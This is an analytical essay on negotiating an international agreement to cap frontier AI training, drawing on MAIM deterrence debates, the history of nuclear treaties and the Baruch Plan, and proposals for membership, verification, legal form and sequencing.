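Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear project and American cyber operations against North Korea's. Of these targets, only North Korea had nuclear weapons, and the operations against it were covert. These cases are weak precedents for openly attacking the United States, China, Russia or Britain.

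### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think rivals will threaten sabotage whether or not they sign a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They might start with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or power plants. Because each state would expect this, none would try. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it can do harm.

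Critics have questioned almost every part of this. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that nobody could tell when a state had crossed the line. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at fully automated AI research, but AI takes over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. The final steps might also happen too fast for others to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections give months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that vague threats can still deter. For example, the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

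The experience of 2026 favours the critics on this point. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate only roughly how much AI was speeding up research there. A foreign intelligence agency would have even less information. A vague threat may make a government cautious, but the government will not know from it when to stop.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and an AI developer can restart training from saved weights. In the war games that informed the essay, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful. A state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and if it continued anyway, the others would have clear evidence of its intentions. Delay would also give an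 inspection process more time.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the threat of sabotage is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks it is unsafe, because each would watch the other so nervously that it might start a war over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that the chip supply chain is fragile. They blame the risk of war on the race to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is plausible, but a government that publicly commits to sabotage may find it harder to back down in a crisis.

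The two sides also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and would not restrict the pace of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that drastic hardening could look like an escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became immune to hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Dispersal and concealment would also undermine a treaty, because inspectors could no longer tell a protected data centre from a covert one.

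Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The estimates are personal judgements, but even someone who finds the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) fairly convincing should not rely on it alone.

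Delaney concludes that such a standoff could last only with good verification, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to help persuade states to accept verification. MIRI considers this circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to win them inspections. A treaty could avoid this problem by following MIRI's advice to draw the line much earlier, at chip production or large clusters. A state might then consider sabotage over an undeclared data centre, which it has some chance of finding with its own satellites and spies.

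Covert sabotage could damage an agreement even if the sabotage succeeded. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a state cannot easily deter attacks by threatening punishment if it can't tell who carried them out. If a power failure ruined a permitted training run, the host country might blame the other parties and expel their inspectors.

### How the nuclear treaties ended

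The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk, but the United States left in 2002, although Russia was complying. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. American officials wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea, a threat the two sides had not had in mind when they signed the treaty in 1972.

Cheating played a larger part in the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and inspectors could not settle the matter because their right to visit had expired in 2001. Five years of complaints and sanctions did not change Russian policy, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which was building many missiles of the same range.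 Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because it thought the balance of power had moved against it since the treaty was signed in 1987. If so, punishment alone would not have solved the problem.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Both governments said they still kept to the limits, but they no longer exchanged the data the treaty required, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports.

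The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump made no commitment because he wanted an agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate.

On the day New START expired, the US and Russian militaries agreed to resume high-level talks, which had stopped in 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. When the six months ended, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no such discussions and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*,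 2026).

China, Russia and the United States promised at the Shenzhen summit in November to discuss nuclear risks but took no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump told Fox News that China would stop building only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". By early December the United States and Russia had gone ten months without treaty limits on their nuclear forces.

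New START's limits outlasted its inspections by nearly six years, partly because satellites can still count missile silos and bombers. An AI agreement would probably not last that long without inspectors. Satellites can't show what chips are calculating, so each country would soon have to assume the others were cheating.

### Conditions that helped agreements last

The United States and the Soviet Union could accept equal ceilings because their arsenals were roughly equal. The United States has far more computing power for AI than China, and the ratio may change quickly. Perkovich warns that a country left at a disadvantage by such a shift will want to cheat or withdraw. China was outside New START, but its growing arsenal gave Washington a reason to let the treaty lapse. A new AI power could have the same effect on an agreement among the four countries.

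A nuclear power with thousands of warheads gained little from hiding a few more, so slow detection did not matter much. A covert AI project might bring a far greater advantage, depending on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. The advantage would be smaller if the other countries could catch up within weeks. But breakout times are getting shorter, which makes slow detection more dangerous each year.

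Winning domestic support for arms control has often been expensive. Perkovich writes that American presidents usually need the backing of military leaders, and get it by promising money for other weapons. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using arms talks to push Congress into spending more. AI companies and the Pentagon might similarly ask for subsidies or large contracts for permitted AI in return for accepting a cap. The agreement might still not outlast an election. The Iran deal was not a treaty, so Trump could leave it without asking Congress. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be politically harder to abandon, though Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate.

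Perkovich notes that governments without opposition parties or a free press may find it safer to break agreements, so cheating may carry less political risk for China and Russia. American leaders would therefore worry about secret violations by their rivals, and better inspections would address that fear. Inspections would not address Chinese and Russian leaders' fear that the next American president would withdraw.

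Negotiators have more control over how easily they can revise an agreement. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, and the two governments cut this to one in 1974. New START was less flexible because it allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, so they needed a new deal by 2026.

### Withdrawal and revision

The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, and New START required three. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it refused, the others might attack. These terms would prevent a state from leaving and immediately starting a forbidden training run, but few governments would sign a treaty that penalized leaving so heavily. The United States, for example, would risk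 losing the world's largest stock of AI chips.

A milder clause could keep all limits and inspections in force until the last day of the notice period. The departing state would keep its chips, but in small groups with slow connections. The other states would have the full notice period, plus the time needed to rewire the chips, to negotiate or prepare. A government could still ignore the notice period, but doing so would reveal its plans.

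The agreement should also specify what happens if a party suspends inspections without withdrawing, as Russia did in 2023. For example, if inspectors lost access to a declared site for more than three days, the host might have to switch off its largest clusters until they returned. If it refused, the other parties could immediately suspend their own limits or stop chip sales.

Scher and colleagues would hold a review conference every three years and allow quicker technical changes. A ceiling left unchanged between conferences could become badly out of date, so annual revision based on measurements would be safer. Their draft treaty lets the technical body test models from declared training runs, so it could measure how much compute developers need to reach a given capability. If they needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score one year and 4 × 10²³ the next, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall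 by the same proportion, to 4 × 10²³, unless all parties agreed on another figure.

Governments that wanted a higher ceiling would have an incentive to understate their progress. The technical body could guard against this by using the most efficient run from any party and by changing some of the test questions each year.

The agreement also needs a way to loosen its limits. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can prevent misuse. These conditions are open to dispute, and a government that was behind might always find the evidence insufficient. Still, the leading country would have less reason to withdraw if it could regain some freedom by passing agreed safety tests.

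## Deciding who signs and in what order

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between the two would cover most frontier AI from the start. If they have the same share of the world's stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 2 million are in other countries. A developer that gathered a twentieth of those at one site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months. Adding members would bring more of this computing power under the agreement, but would make the agreement slower to negotiate and harder to change.

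### Two members, four or eight

Suppose every member must approve any change to the limits, and each has an 80% chance of approving a given change, independently of the others. The table shows how the chance of agreement falls as the number of members grows.

| Members | What the additions bring | Chance that all approve a change |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Most of the compute and most frontier developers | 64% |
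| Plus Britain and Russia | Google DeepMind's London staff, British testing expertise and a right to inspect Russian sites | 41% |
| Plus Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | Control over most new advanced chips and the machines that make them | 17% |

Britain could be most useful in the trials that come before an agreement. It has an AI Security Institute and experience of building inspection equipment with Norway, which had fewer secrets to protect. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists practised checking the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead, using a device that confirmed what was inside without revealing the design. But Britain would not be a neutral host. On 15 November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and China objected to "exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign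 SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories promised to help enforce one another's rules against "undue access, influence, or control", according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). Britain would have to explain why allowing a Chinese inspector into a British data centre did not count as undue access.

Russia matters to an agreement mainly because of its territory. If Russia stayed outside, as China stayed outside the 1963 test ban, a Chinese company could send chips to a closed military site in Siberia, and inspectors would have no right to follow them. If Russia joined with a veto, it could block a lower training limit or a finding against China, or demand sanctions relief in return for its consent. The other three countries would want Russia to accept inspections without gaining a veto, while Moscow would want something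 close to the opposite, a veto without inspections.

A training cap may depend more on Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan than on Britain or Russia, because TSMC, ASML and two of the three main memory makers are based there. Their governments can block exports, as the Dutch did in 2019 when they stopped ASML from sending its most advanced machine to China. Together they could refuse to supply anyone outside the agreement who was building a large cluster, but they could do nothing about chips already sold. A production cap would hurt some of their most important companies, so they would want compensation.

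Beijing claims Taiwan and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Diplomats have found ways around this before. Taiwan belongs to APEC under the name Chinese Taipei, and the IAEA has inspected its nuclear sites for decades even though Taiwan is not a member. An AI inspectorate could make a similar arrangement for TSMC's chip factories.

Beijing would also notice that the United States and its partners would have six votes in a group of eight. Among the new members, Japan and South Korea helped found Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Tanner and colleagues report that the Netherlands joined in June 2026 and that Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement.

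Scher and colleagues would let every country join the agreement, but at first only the United States and China would have a vote. The two would form an executive council that appoints the head of the inspectorate, sets its budget and decides policy by consensus. Either could veto a decision by the technical staff. Other governments could suggest amendments and, if invited, join the council's debates, but any amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. Countries that stayed out would lose the right to own large chip clusters.

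This would keep decisions fairly quick and give China equality with the United States. But Russia would be unlikely to sign a treaty that ranked it below China, and South Korea would be letting two foreign governments decide how many chips it could make. The draft allows the council to expand, but a smaller concession would be to give the other members the full inspection data, which the draft guarantees only to the United States and China, and to let chip-producing countries vote, but only on production limits.

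### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and would license and inspect the rest. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no country could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after this system was working. Baruch said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up "winning weapons", in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

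Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban.

Each side chose the order that was safer for itself. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after the war and relied on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet army. If it had disarmed first and the talks on inspection had then failed, it would have had nothing to bargain with. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others.

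Baruch proposed carrying out his plan in stages but never gave a date or a test for the stage that mattered most to Moscow, the end of American bomb production. The experts who drafted an earlier version of the plan had not wanted to include stages, because they thought stages would show distrust. They added a vague section on them when their superiors insisted.

On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was a dead letter, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

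A better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, but Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared sites. Both governments did disagree about the order of steps, but the dispute also gave them a respectable reason to refuse a deal they already distrusted.

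American officials also disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Two of the government's leading scientific advisers expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected it to take about 20. Anyone who believed Groves saw little reason to hurry or compromise. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

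### The same dispute over AI

Washington would reasonably want inspectors to count China's chips before American companies stopped training, and Beijing would reasonably want that training, or the export controls on chips, to end before it showed foreigners where its data centres were.

Suppose inspections take a year to set up and China is six months behind the United States. If the United States stops first and China secretly continues, China could catch up by the middle of the year and be six months ahead by the end. If China opens its sites first, it gives the United States a list of targets and may get nothing in return, because a new president could cancel the American pause. Short, simultaneous steps would reduce both risks. If each step lasted three months and the next depended on a successful check, the United States would lose about half its lead if China cheated, and China would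 have revealed only some of its sites. This assumes that the early checks work, so governments would need to test them before stopping anything important.

China is in a better position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because it already has advanced models of its own. But a cap on new training would let American companies keep their best existing models, and China could call that a monopoly too. The United States could respond by releasing chips in stages as China opened its sites to inspectors.

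### Six stages towards a halt

Scher and colleagues describe one way to build up to their treaty, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

1. The American and Chinese leaders ban certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
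2. Senior officials get secure communication channels. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on and where the data centres are. They also give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the training ban and research restrictions, and test ways to check what chips are doing.
4. The full treaty takes effect, with other countries joining.
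5. Researchers work on controlling superintelligence, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and on the balance of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

By December 2026 the United States and China had completed only parts of the first two stages. They had agreed to set up an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. They had not made any promise about cyberattacks or exchanged lists of data centres. The scenario also shares a weakness with the Baruch Plan, because it gives no test for moving from one stage to the next.

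The timetable for registering chips is much more exact. Once the treaty took effect, governments would register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 could wait until the second year. These dates roughly match the time each cluster would need to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP if it ran at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That would take 10,000 chips 1.2 days, 1,000 chips 12 days and 100 chips 117 days. Inspectors would therefore reach most clusters at about the time they could hit that total. They would probably be too late for the largest clusters, since 100,000 chips would need less than three hours.

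### Which agencies would have to agree

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, predicts layered cooperation rather than a single arms-control treaty. It expects one to two years of talks to produce technical exchanges between testing bodies, political oversight by diplomats and security officials, and narrow measures on dangers that both governments already recognise. Measures on cybersecurity and the misuse of biology would come first. Measures on loss of control and self-improving AI might follow if the talks went very well.

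The roadmap describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can give orders.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); National Nuclear Security Administration | Institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Security | National Security Agency; the White House cyber director; the civilian cybersecurity agency | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
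| Rules and industry | Commerce Department; White House science office | Cyberspace Administration; planning agency; industry and science ministries |
| Negotiation | Treasury and State Departments | Foreign and commerce ministries; Vice Premier He Lifeng |

CAISI has more experience testing AI models than any other part of the US government, but companies cooperate voluntarily and it cannot delay a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Its Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes rather than an agency, and does no testing itself. China's foreign ministry can sign statements on AI, but it cannot direct the army, the security services or the planners who would have to carry them out.

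The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society says this was mainly because general diplomats ran it without technical bodies with ongoing work. Nuclear risk might be a better starting point for talks between experts. Neither government wants AI to help other countries or terrorists build weapons, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

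This explains slow follow-through better than it explains the refusal of caps. Trump himself opposed limits on development, and a stronger CAISI would not have changed his mind. A negotiator could pursue both the roadmap and the first three stages of Scher and colleagues' scenario. The two plans differ on the cap, because the Asia Society doubts that an arms-control framework suits a technology with such large commercial interests.

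### A treaty, an executive agreement or national rules

In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can defeat it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban by 51 votes to 48. Baruch needed the Senate's support before he negotiated with the Russians. The chairman of its foreign relations committee backed his appointment once Baruch had promised in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosure of secrets without safeguards, and no agreement without Congress's consent. Opponents of an AI treaty already have arguments to use, including Dodge and Hochberg's.

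A US president can sign an executive agreement without the Senate, and the next president can abandon it just as easily. Under a 1961 act, however, the president may not commit the country to a militarily significant limit on its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would dispute whether a civilian data centre is an armament, but a military one would be harder to exempt. An executive agreement also could not force private companies to admit foreign inspectors unless existing law allowed it.

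An agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary legislation falls between the two. Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet missiles this way in 1972. In practice, such an agreement usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, seven fewer than a treaty needs for approval when every senator votes.

Countries can adopt parallel national rules without signing a joint document. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. This was fast, but nobody could inspect the results, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

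The United States is closest to this approach on AI. On 3 December 2026, officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which had promised to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also pledged to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). China could match this with its own binding rules, and the two governments could compare the results. But the American pledges cover the safety of models, not the size of training runs, and they give China no right to check anything.

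The United States could quickly require companies to report large AI training runs. President Biden did this by executive order in 2023, using the Defense Production Act to cover runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could restore it in a day, and a later one could revoke it again.

Approval would be easier in Britain, China and Russia than in the United States. China's top legislature and Russia's parliament are unlikely to reject a treaty that their leaders want. A British government has to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay it repeatedly but rarely tries. All three countries would therefore worry most about the US Senate and the next American election.

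The parties can use different kinds of agreement for different commitments. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear control grew from separate agreements, including the IAEA's statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, and START in 1991. Governments could use quick executive agreements for the early steps and a treaty for the cap.

### From an incident channel to a cap

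The sequence below is one plausible route. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Members | Legal form | Evidence for going further | What would halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | United States and China | Executive agreement | Prompt replies to test messages, and a report of a real accident that the other side had not yet found | Silence or a lie about a serious incident |
| Joint verification tests | The same two, with Britain as a possible host | Agreement between agencies | Equipment detects 29 hidden training runs in a row, and inspectors fail to learn planted secrets | A leak of real secrets |
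| Notice of large runs | All four | Matching national laws | A year of notices that fit satellite images and chip records | A large run that nobody declared |
| Caps with inspections | All four and the chip-producing countries | Treaty, or a law through both houses of Congress | Checks work on thousands of chips, and governments would have time to respond to a breakout | Loss of access, or an outsider close to the frontier |

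The incident channel can't provide evidence of good faith until the two sides use it to share substantive information. In September Bessent said he wanted them to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Answering a test message shows only that someone is monitoring the channel. Admitting an embarrassing accident before the other side discovers it would be much stronger evidence, because the admission would hurt a government that planned to cheat.

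In the joint tests, each country's experts would try to hide forbidden training from the other's equipment, starting with one rack and working up to about a thousand chips. Catching all 29 hidden runs would be good evidence that the equipment catches more than 90% of them, because equipment with a 90% detection rate would have only a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of a perfect score. It would be little evidence that the equipment could detect ways of hiding training that nobody had tried. A failed test should not end this step, since the purpose is to find failures, but the tests would be pointless if either side hid its failures from the other.

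The first duty to include Britain and Russia would be notifying the other countries of large training runs. Russia might have nothing to report for years, but it would receive the others' notices and could claim equal status, and the others would give up little by allowing this. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would suit a first attempt, because finishing such a run within a month takes a site large enough for satellites to see. A trade dispute could stop this step even if every notice was accurate. If Washington tightened its chip controls again, Beijing might well withhold its notices in response.

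The first cap could be slightly above the largest run that anyone had declared. Neither leading country would lose an existing capability, and inspectors could gain experience before a lower limit made cheating more tempting. The chip-producing countries would have to join by the time the limit was lowered, or an outsider could buy the chips that members no longer used for training. The agreement should name the checks that have to succeed and the day on which every party stops after they do, neither of which Baruch gave Moscow.

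All this could take too long. The first layers might take one or two years, as the Asia Society expects, but Harack and colleagues think checks on what data centres compute need five years of serious work. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall 243-fold over those five years. The parties should therefore set the level of the cap last.

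A serious accident could also make governments want to stop AI development at once. They could then reverse part of the sequence and switch off their largest declared training clusters first, because inspectors can check that with existing equipment. They would still need trained inspectors and an agreed text within days, and they would have these only if the earlier steps had prepared them.
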